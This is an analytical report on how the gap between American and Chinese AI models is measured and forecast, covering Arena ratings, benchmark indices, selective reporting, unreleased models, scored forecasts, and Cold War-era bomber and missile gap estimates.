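On the website Arena, users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used these ratings to conclude that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed." In March 2026, the top-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top-rated Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent.

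The percentage means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero, so only differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 instead would widen it to 8.4 percent, without any model getting better or worse.

On the standard chess rating scale, the higher-rated model's chance of winning a comparison is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the difference in ratings. With a 39-point difference, the leader wins about 56 percent of the time. So users only slightly preferred the American model, which supports Stanford HAI's conclusion if the question is which chatbot people like better.

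The same ratings can be converted to a lag in months. The best American model had a rating of 1,405 in February 2025, and American labs took 13 months to reach 1,503, a gain of about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months of progress. This conversion is rough, since American models may not have improved evenly, but five months is within Epoch's range. Stanford HAI and Epoch therefore disagree less about the models than their headlines suggest, because the same gap sounds like a tie when reported as a 56 percent win rate and like a lead when reported as five months.

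Voters may also miss differences that matter. Two models can answer an ordinary question equally well even if only one could carry out a long research project.

### Composite scores

A composite score is a weighted average of several tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis chooses both the tests and the weights.

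The gap on this index varied widely during 2026. In April, the best American model scored 60 and the best Chinese models scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By October the gap had narrowed to three points. Artificial Analysis then replaced or revised several tests, and the gap widened to 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, while Tom's Hardware gives 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points. The gap grew by nine points because the test changed and by six more because an American lab released a better model. Someone who compared only the September and November figures would probably conclude, wrongly, that Chinese models had suddenly become much worse.

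The October revision also made most of the index private, meaning labs cannot see the questions or the answers. But the widest differences were on two tests that are not private: HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. Using the company's weights, these two tests account for about seven of the 12 points between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the results don't show that Chinese models had been doing well only on questions they had seen. The new index was also harder, which probably matters as much as the secrecy. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test.

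Scores also depend on how much work the tester pays for. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task. The low score is 11 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

A large gap in points can amount to a lag of only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best proprietary models as of December 3. A three-month lag is compatible with a gap of 18 points if the leaders have been improving very fast, and the top score on the Intelligence Index rose by seven points between late October and November.

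### Compute

Comparing two models by training compute gives a much larger gap than comparing them by capability. Epoch estimates that xAI used 33 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, yet Grok 4 is only two points ahead on Epoch's index. GPT-5 scores higher than both, and Epoch thinks OpenAI trained it with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch labels all three compute figures speculative, but training compute would still be a poor measure of capability even if they were far off.

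### The estimates together

Three further estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly compares China with the United States, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, put the lag at 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from the research group METR on how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. In October, Epoch estimated the hacking lag at six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

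| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Dates of equal scores on a combined index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Users' votes | 39 rating points, or 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Dates of equal scores in five fields | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
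| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in Clark | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Early October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | Scores on the benchmark LiveBench | 3% |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
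| Late October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Average of nine tests | 12 points |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis and Tom's Hardware | The same index | 18 points (65 against 47) |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Dates of equal scores | 93 days |

Most of the estimates in months fall between three and eight, and they don't show a clear trend. Part of the spread is real, because the gap changes with every major release. But the two estimates for Kimi K3 are for the same model in the same month, and one is more than three times the other. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because it accounts for how hard each test is, while the Artificial Analysis index at the time gave 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

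*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from the AI safety research program SPAR, examines how much the measured gap depends on the method. It uses data on 447 models from three sources and measures the gap at the frontier with three metrics. For March 2026, the estimates ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 percent, nearly a fivefold difference. As with the Arena figure, these percentages can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores were rising. The study concludes that confident claims about the gap are poorly supported in either direction.

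### Tests that flatter the laggard

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, found a lag of about eight months. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3. According to scaling01, 24 of them tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or the use of very long documents. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

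American labs do this too. SPAR found that scores reported by developers were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no statistically significant difference between the two countries. If both sides exaggerate equally, the exaggeration largely cancels out when an analyst compares one developer's figures with another's, but not when one score comes from a developer and the other from an independent tester. A five-point error would be larger than many of the gaps people argue about. The evidence is thin, however, because the study had only 194 comparisons between developer and independent scores.

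A model can also do well on a public test because its developer trained it on the same or similar questions. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs may be teaching to the test without meaning to. This is good evidence that public tests understate the gap, although private tests may differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

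Arena has a related weakness. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues showing that training on Arena-style conversations improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. Labs may also be able to test several versions of a model there before choosing which to publish. A lab could climb the rankings this way without making its model much more capable.

A test that both models have nearly mastered will also show a small gap, however different the models are. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96 percent on a mathematics contest in CAISI's suite, but on a private programming test GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent. Adding more nearly mastered tests to an average therefore makes the weaker model look closer to the stronger one.

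Comparing scores by percentage can understate the gap. In Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The Chinese model's score was 3 percent lower, but it lost 14 percent more points (18.9 against 16.6). On the harder Artificial Analysis index later that month, an updated version of V4.1 Flash scored 32, while Opus 5.5 scored 58.

Replacing old tests makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to use one set to compare models from several years. Epoch and CAISI estimate the difficulty of each test so that they can put old and new models on one scale. But the scale treats capability as a single quantity, and the gap differs a great deal from one skill to another.

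Kimi K3 is the clearest case of the measured gap depending on the test. In July 2026 it beat the best American models in Arena's tests of website design, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said it had reset the race overnight. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. A government worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the cyber results than to the website design results.

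Even within hacking, the measured gap varies with the length of the task. The UK AI Security Institute found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. If that figure holds up, short tests would understate the gap on long tasks, which matter most for automating research.

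### Models that outsiders cannot test

CAISI compares only models that labs have publicly released, and most other estimates depend heavily on release dates. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. The company announced it on April 7 and gave it to about 40 partners. On June 9 it launched Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated score on Epoch's index. If a Chinese model matches that score, its lag will be three and a half months longer when counted from February rather than June.

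The correction is simple when the delays are known:

actual lag = measured lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release.

Suppose the measured lag is seven months, American labs hold their models for three and a half months before release, and Chinese labs hold theirs for one. The actual lag is then nine and a half months. If a Chinese lab had secretly held its best model for six months, the actual lag would be four and a half months.

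The American delay is at least partly visible because labs often disclose when they began using a model, but the Chinese delay is harder to judge. ChinaTalk's view that Chinese labs tend to release models quickly is plausible, since they compete for users and have less to lose from being copied. A lab that was secretly far ahead would also probably release something well above its earlier trend at some point. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was less than a month ahead of the Chinese trend. This is mild evidence against large hidden leads at Chinese companies, but it doesn't apply to a government project that never releases anything.

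The measured gap also depends on whether a model with restricted access counts as released. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. While it was off, Sacks said GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic," according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). That comparison excluded Fable 5, which scored about 17 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on an average of benchmarks. Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts that one could put the Chinese model four to seven months behind, but only by counting from public release and ignoring Mythos-class models, missing features and its weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks.

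### Who is measuring

Sacks went on to say that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down," a political argument that a small gap supports. A small gap is also politically useful to Mozilla, which promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and could have the opposite interest. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the center probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had been fairly steady. CAISI also headlined an earlier report on DeepSeek with "shortcomings and risks," which a neutral laboratory would not normally do. But it published its method, and its estimate of eight months matches Tveit Ihle's independent finding for private tests, so the estimate seems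 more trustworthy than the way CAISI presents its results.

A government official who wants to show that export controls are working would prefer estimates that show a large lead, while one who wants fewer regulations would prefer estimates that show a small one. Developers sometimes claim less than they could. According to *A week of new models*, in the newsletter aicentral, DeepSeek's technical report put V4 three to six months behind the frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a shorter lag.

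### Gaps between labs

The leading American labs are so close that their ranking depends on which test is used and in which week. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena. The top lab's model would beat the fourth lab's in about 53 percent of comparisons, and the gap equaled about three months of progress at the previous year's pace.

In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and that Argon was closer to the frontier than any Google model since February. Google then took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with Gemini 4 Carbon, before Anthropic regained it with Fable 5.2 in November, according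 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Unreleased internal models distort comparisons between labs more than comparisons between countries. A three-month release delay would change a seven-month lag between the United States and China by less than half, but it could easily reverse the order of two American labs. A lab that leads the public rankings by a few weeks therefore can't tell from them whether it is really ahead.

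## How accurate forecasts of AI gaps have been

People have been forecasting the gap between American and Chinese AI for several years, and some of those forecasts have now come due.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast needs a measure, a threshold and a date before anyone can score it. An October 2024 question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by ...* (2024), had all three. For it, 88 forecasters estimated the chance that a Chinese model would rank in the top three on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, within a year. Their combined forecast was 30 percent. DeepSeek's R1 model ranked third on January 23, 2025, so the answer was yes.

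A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 30 percent forecast scores 0.49, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten. Judging the forecasters would require many such questions, and there are very few about the gap.

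A forecast with no threshold for success is easy to grade generously. In 2018, the annual State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would make a significant research breakthrough. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this as a success because Chinese labs won a computer-vision contest and trained an image-recognition model in four minutes. It reports that 33 of the publication's 69 forecasts since 2018 (48 percent) have come true. That rate is hard to interpret because the forecasters chose the questions, gave no probabilities and graded themselves.

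People forecast AI gaps in several ways. Some ask experts for their judgment. Others project how many chips each side will have and how capable an AI those chips will let it build. Scenario writers use such projections to describe how events might unfold. Prediction markets let traders bet on the outcome. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 9 cents, traders put the chance at about 9 percent.

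The simplest method is to extend a line through past test scores, which can go wrong quickly. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena fell from 103 rating points in January 2024 to 23 in February 2025, according to Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*. At that rate, about six points a month, China would have drawn level by June 2025. But The Next Web (2026) gives a gap of 39 points for March 2026. In mid-May, leading Chinese models were 40 to 80 points behind, according to Polymarket's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*

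### The surprise of DeepSeek R1

In 2023 and 2024, many people greatly overestimated how far China was behind the United States in AI, putting the gap at two to three years. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has not exceeded 14 months since 2023, and adding a few months for unreleased American models would still leave it under two years.

The RAND forecasters took China more seriously but did not expect it to succeed so soon. If they thought a Chinese model was equally likely to reach the top three at any point in the year, a 30 percent chance over 12 months implies only about a 10 percent chance in the first three and a half months. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the consensus at 26 percent in early November 2024, and it had risen only to 30 percent when the question closed.

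Investors seem to have been surprised too. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost $593 billion in market value the week after R1's release, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

In 2024, State of AI Report predicted that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek later reported that its R1 model scored 79.8 percent to o1's 79.2 percent on a mathematics contest, and 49.2 percent to 48.9 percent on a programming test. The margins are tiny and come from DeepSeek's own tests, but they fit the forecast. The report did not predict that the developer would be Chinese, so its forecast was about open models more than about China.

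DeepSeek's release of R1 made it easy to overestimate Chinese labs. Early reports that DeepSeek had spent only $6 million suggested that China had found a way around its shortage of chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites later analysis that put the cost closer to $1.6 billion, though that figure may cover more than training one model. It also attributes DeepSeek's success partly to a large purchase of chips just before American export controls took effect. If so, R1 was weak evidence that Chinese labs would keep closing the gap under those controls.

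### When a release date looks like a trend

In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and that the gap was shrinking. Later that year, Sacks said that the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead," according to Fox Business. Both figures describe the gap at the time, but people used them to argue about what to do next.

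Estimates that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones were about right as descriptions of the gap at the time. When Alibaba released a new version of its Qwen3 model in July 2025, the lag on Epoch AI's index was roughly four months. Chinese progress on the index then stalled. The July model scored 145.3, and the leading Chinese models that followed, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored between 144.6 and 145.3. American models kept improving, and by December the lag had doubled to about eight months. As forecasts of the gap at the end of the year, the estimates were two to five months too low.

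The measured gap varies partly because of how often labs release models. Suppose Chinese labs release a new best model every six months, and each one matches the American frontier of four months earlier. The measured lag is then four months on the day of each release and rises to ten months just before the next. Someone could conclude that the gap shrank by six months overnight by comparing the days before and after a release, or that it more than doubled by comparing the start and end of a cycle, even though the average over each cycle stays at seven months and neither side has gained on the other. A real trend would show up in the lag on successive release days, or in averages over whole cycles.

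A single release can give a misleading picture of an AI gap. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models in the meantime.

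In October, before Artificial Analysis revised its tests, the best Chinese model was three points behind, compared with six in April. Changes in its rank were a poor guide to this progress. A forecaster looking at the ranking in July might have expected a Chinese model to be first by the end of the year, and in September, after the fall from third to ninth, might have concluded that China was dropping out of the race. Rankings exaggerate such changes because they count models, so one company can push a rival down three places by releasing three models.

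State of AI Report also used Kimi K3's results to grade a 2025 forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard. The model took first place on Arena's web development board in July, and the publication called the forecast a hit, while acknowledging that the lead was on one kind of task. Its earlier page, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, had set a stricter standard: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The standard was a lead in broad capability that lasted through routine updates, and the forecast did not meet it.

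### Forecasts that reach toward 2030

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2025, Recorded Future compared the two countries' funding, regulation, talent, adoption, models and compute, and judged that China was unlikely to surpass the United States "sustainably" by then. It added that Chinese models might be better than American ones at times or in some sectors. This is a sensible judgment, but it will be hard to score because Recorded Future did not say how long a lead would have to last to count as sustained.

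Some Chinese researchers were at least as cautious. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One speaker thought even that estimate might be "highly optimistic."

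Their main reason was compute. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much, and that Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve existing customers. Tang Jie of Zhipu added that the gap might be widening unnoticed, because American labs had many unreleased models. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, disagreed. He thought a Chinese company could lead AI in three to five years, as Chinese companies had come to do in electric vehicles, if China made better chips and took more risks in research.

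Chinese researchers who want more chips have a reason to emphasize the shortage. But they also know their own labs' limits better than outsiders do, and a company does not obviously benefit from telling customers that it will probably stay behind. The forecast cannot be checked until 2029 at the earliest.

#### The Chinese lag in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, includes one of the more detailed forecasts of the gap. AI Futures Project, which produced it, expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028. The forecast depends on a projection of compute:

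- In 2024, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15 percent and everyone else had 10 percent. These shares would stay about the same through 2027.
- From 2026, China would pool most of its chips in one national project with 10 percent of the world's compute.
- American compute would remain divided among companies, and the largest American project would have 15 to 20 percent.

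The leading American project would therefore have 1.5 to two times as much compute as the Chinese one, even though the United States would have five times as much as China in total. In the scenario, China still falls behind in software and steals an American model's weights in 2027.

The lag has so far been close to the forecast. It was about eight months at the end of 2025, and most estimates from 2026 are between three and eight months. The reasoning behind the forecast has been less accurate. Chinese labs were still competing with one another in 2026, and Parrack estimated that a leading American lab had 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a larger gap than AI Futures Project assumed. Chinese labs may have stayed about as close as expected because they gained more from following American labs than the forecast assumed, or because compute matters less than it assumed. If either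 is true, pooling could make the lag shorter than the scenario implies.

AI Futures Project's argument that a Chinese advantage in talent would hardly matter is also weaker than it looks. The group supposes that China might have two to four times as many talented researchers, but in its model even a thousandfold increase speeds up progress only 25 times. If returns diminish at a steady rate, however, the same figures imply that four times as many researchers would make progress almost twice as fast, a large effect in a race where the leader has at most twice the laggard's compute.

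Anthropic's forecast that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 is harder to test, because it depends on tighter export controls and an end to distillation. If the lead is still seven months in 2028, Anthropic can reasonably reply that the government didn't do enough. The forecast would be clearly wrong only if the government followed Anthropic's advice and the lead was still much smaller than forecast.

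### Shorter forecasts of the gap

Forecasting panels have asked much more about AI progress than about who will be ahead. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centers, but not the gap between the United States and China.

In April 2026, Sentinel, a team of forecasters, expected an open-source model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos to arrive around December 15, 2026, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. It later gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027, a score it considered about the level of Fable. When a reader asked whether they had changed their minds, the forecasters replied that the two forecasts were roughly consistent and that a chip shortage could stop Chinese models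 from following the trend. The later forecast will be easy to check because it specifies a test, a score and a date.

Traders on prediction markets have mostly bet against a Chinese model taking first place. In May 2026, Polymarket traders strongly expected that no Chinese model would be first on Arena by the end of June. They seem to have been right, since the only Chinese win that State of AI Report found to count was in web development. In Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, traders put the chance at 9 percent. A single day with the top score on Arena's overall text board would be enough. This estimate deserves little weight because traders had exchanged only about $10,600.

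### Forecasts about labs

In 2023, Anthropic reportedly told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterward. If that forecast were right, every lab would have a strong reason to race in those years. Nobody can score it yet, because it doesn't define "too far ahead" and it concerns the years after 2026. But there is little sign of such a lead so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held or shared first place on a major index in the fall of 2026. A company raising money also has a reason to tell investors that this is their last chance.

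*AI 2027* put the other American companies three to nine months behind the leader, which was probably too long. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog later asked which company the project now thought had a lead of zero to two months. The reader argued that no company was ahead overall because each was better at different things. If so, a forecast of the leader's margin has no clear meaning until someone chooses a test.

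Even the leader can change within a year. When Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) opened in December 2024, OpenAI was first on Arena. When it closed in November 2025, Google was first. Forecasters gave Google a 93 percent chance in their final forecast, but they could already see the rankings by then, so that forecast is weak evidence of how well they could have predicted the leader a year ahead.

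In November 2026, Elon Musk predicted that his company's Grok 5 would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times UK reported. Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored seven points higher than Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, so Grok 5 could pass Opus 5.5 and still trail Fable 5.2.

### The record

The table lists the main forecasts, along with two estimates of the gap at the time that people used as guides to the future.

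| Date | Claim | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | China is two to three years behind | Judgment | Wrong: 14 months at most |
| 2023 | Leaders of 2025–26 will be too far ahead to catch (Anthropic, reportedly) | Company's judgment | **Unresolved**, little sign of it |
| October 2024 | 30% chance of a Chinese model in Arena's top three within a year (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | Crowd forecast | Happened in three and a half months |
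| 2024 | An open-source model will surpass o1 (State of AI Report) | Judgment | Right: DeepSeek R1 |
| December 2024 | Google will be first on Arena in November 2025: 93% at close (Good Judgment Open) | Crowd forecast | Right, but the figure is from the end |
| April 2025 | Other American labs are three to nine months behind the leader (*AI 2027*) | Scenario | Probably too long |
| April 2025 | China will be three to six months behind through 2028 (AI Futures Project) | Scenario and compute projection | **Unresolved**, close so far |
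| May 2025 | China is unlikely to overtake lastingly by 2030 (Recorded Future) | Expert judgment | **Unresolved** |
| 2025 | The United States is three to six months ahead (Sacks, in Fox Business) | Judgment | About right in July, too short by December |
| 2025 | A Chinese lab will top a major leaderboard (State of AI Report) | Judgment | Disputed: first on one task only |
| January 2026 | Less than 20% chance that China overtakes in three to five years (researchers, in eWeek) | Expert judgment | **Unresolved** until 2029–31 |
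| May 2026 | No Chinese model will be first on Arena by June 30 (Polymarket) | Market | Apparently right |
| 2026 | 9% chance of a Chinese model in first place by December 31 (Polymarket) | Market | **Unresolved** |
| 2026 | 73% chance of a Chinese model at 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027 (Sentinel) | Forecasting team | **Unresolved** |
| November 2026 | Grok 5 will pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months (Musk) | Company's judgment | **Unresolved** |

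### Errors about speed and errors about the gap

A forecaster can be very wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about who is ahead and by how much. Suppose someone expects American labs to reach a certain level in January 2028 and Chinese labs to reach it in July 2028. If the American labs get there in January 2027 and the Chinese labs in July 2027, the forecast is wrong by a year about both dates but right about the six-month gap. If the Chinese labs get there in April 2027 instead, the forecast gap is also three months too long.

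Forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

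Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. If the same rule applied to Musk's forecast of two or three months, the actual time could be as long as nine months.

Forecasts over a single year have sometimes been much better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also close on most other tests, although they underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 points. But in late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to reach 33 percent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

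The *AI 2027* scenario shows that a forecast can overestimate the speed of AI progress and still be fairly accurate about how far China lags. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and Todd gives a later figure of 70 to 90 percent. Superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but that doesn't show whether they were also wrong about China's lag.

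The speed of progress still affects how large a capability gap a given lag produces. If the leader's systems become twice as capable every seven months, a seven-month lag leaves the laggard's systems half as capable. If capability doubles every three and a half months, the same lag leaves them a quarter as capable. Someone who correctly forecasts a seven-month lead but underestimates the speed of progress will underestimate the capability gap and expect more time to act before AI reaches dangerous levels.

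Forecasts of the gap have erred in both directions. Before R1, forecasters tended to underestimate China. The estimates of two to three years were far too long, and the RAND forecasters thought a Chinese success less likely than not. After R1, forecasters commonly expected the gap to keep closing, as Recorded Future's remark about a shortening lag implied, but it widened. They seem to have given too much weight to recent events, although the evidence for this is only a handful of forecasts, and the accuracy of most of them depended on the same surprise.

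Forecasters should probably also be less certain. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90 percent sure were right. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the answer. The question was about AI progress in general, but people who state the American lead to within a few months may be making the same mistake.

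A forecaster who always predicted a seven-month lag would have been within about four months of nearly every 2026 estimate given in months. This is partly hindsight, because seven months is an average that includes later data, but it is a useful standard because none of the forecasts above has clearly beaten it. Even with this rule, a country that wanted to slow down without being overtaken, and allowed for a four-month error, could safely use only three months of a seven-month lead.

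## How accurate forecasts of weapons gaps were, 1940s to 1960s

Most forecasts of the AI gap are too recent to check for accuracy, but American forecasts of German and Soviet weapons can be compared with declassified records of what those countries built.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many scientists on the American project feared that Germany was ahead. They knew almost nothing about the German work, so they judged its progress by what German scientists were capable of.

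*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the project's preference for speed over safety partly to this uncertainty. In the paper's account, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but some members worried until after the first test.

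The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb was too distant to affect the war. The Americans learned this from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team found a German physicist's papers, which indicated that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In April 1945, it found the last German experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. That reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which an American reactor had done in December 1942, so Germany was more than two years behind on an early step toward a bomb.

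The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because Germany was not building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan and had already spent heavily, so the project no longer depended on fear of a German bomb. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But he could not have known that in 1939, and wrongly assuming that Germany was behind could have been disastrous. That was a good reason to start the project, but it does not justify continuing after November 1944.

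### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 new long-range bombers. By most accounts, the Soviets had flown some of the same aircraft past twice. American analysts estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed the Soviet Union wanted a fleet to match the American one. By 1956, they expected the Soviet Union to have about 800 heavy bombers in 1960. It had fewer than 200 that year, so the forecast was at least four times the actual number.

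The high figure helped the US Air Force, which was buying B-52 bombers. Senator Stuart Symington, who had once run the Air Force, held hearings on the danger in 1956, and Congress gave the Air Force hundreds of millions of dollars more than President Eisenhower requested.

That July, the United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union, and their photographs of bomber bases showed far fewer aircraft than analysts expected. This ended the bomber gap, but the next one soon followed. The Soviets were by then putting their main effort into missiles, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*

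### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. The US Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to have. It based the forecast on the capacity of Soviet factories, according to a Foreign Policy article summarized in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*. In mid-1960, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

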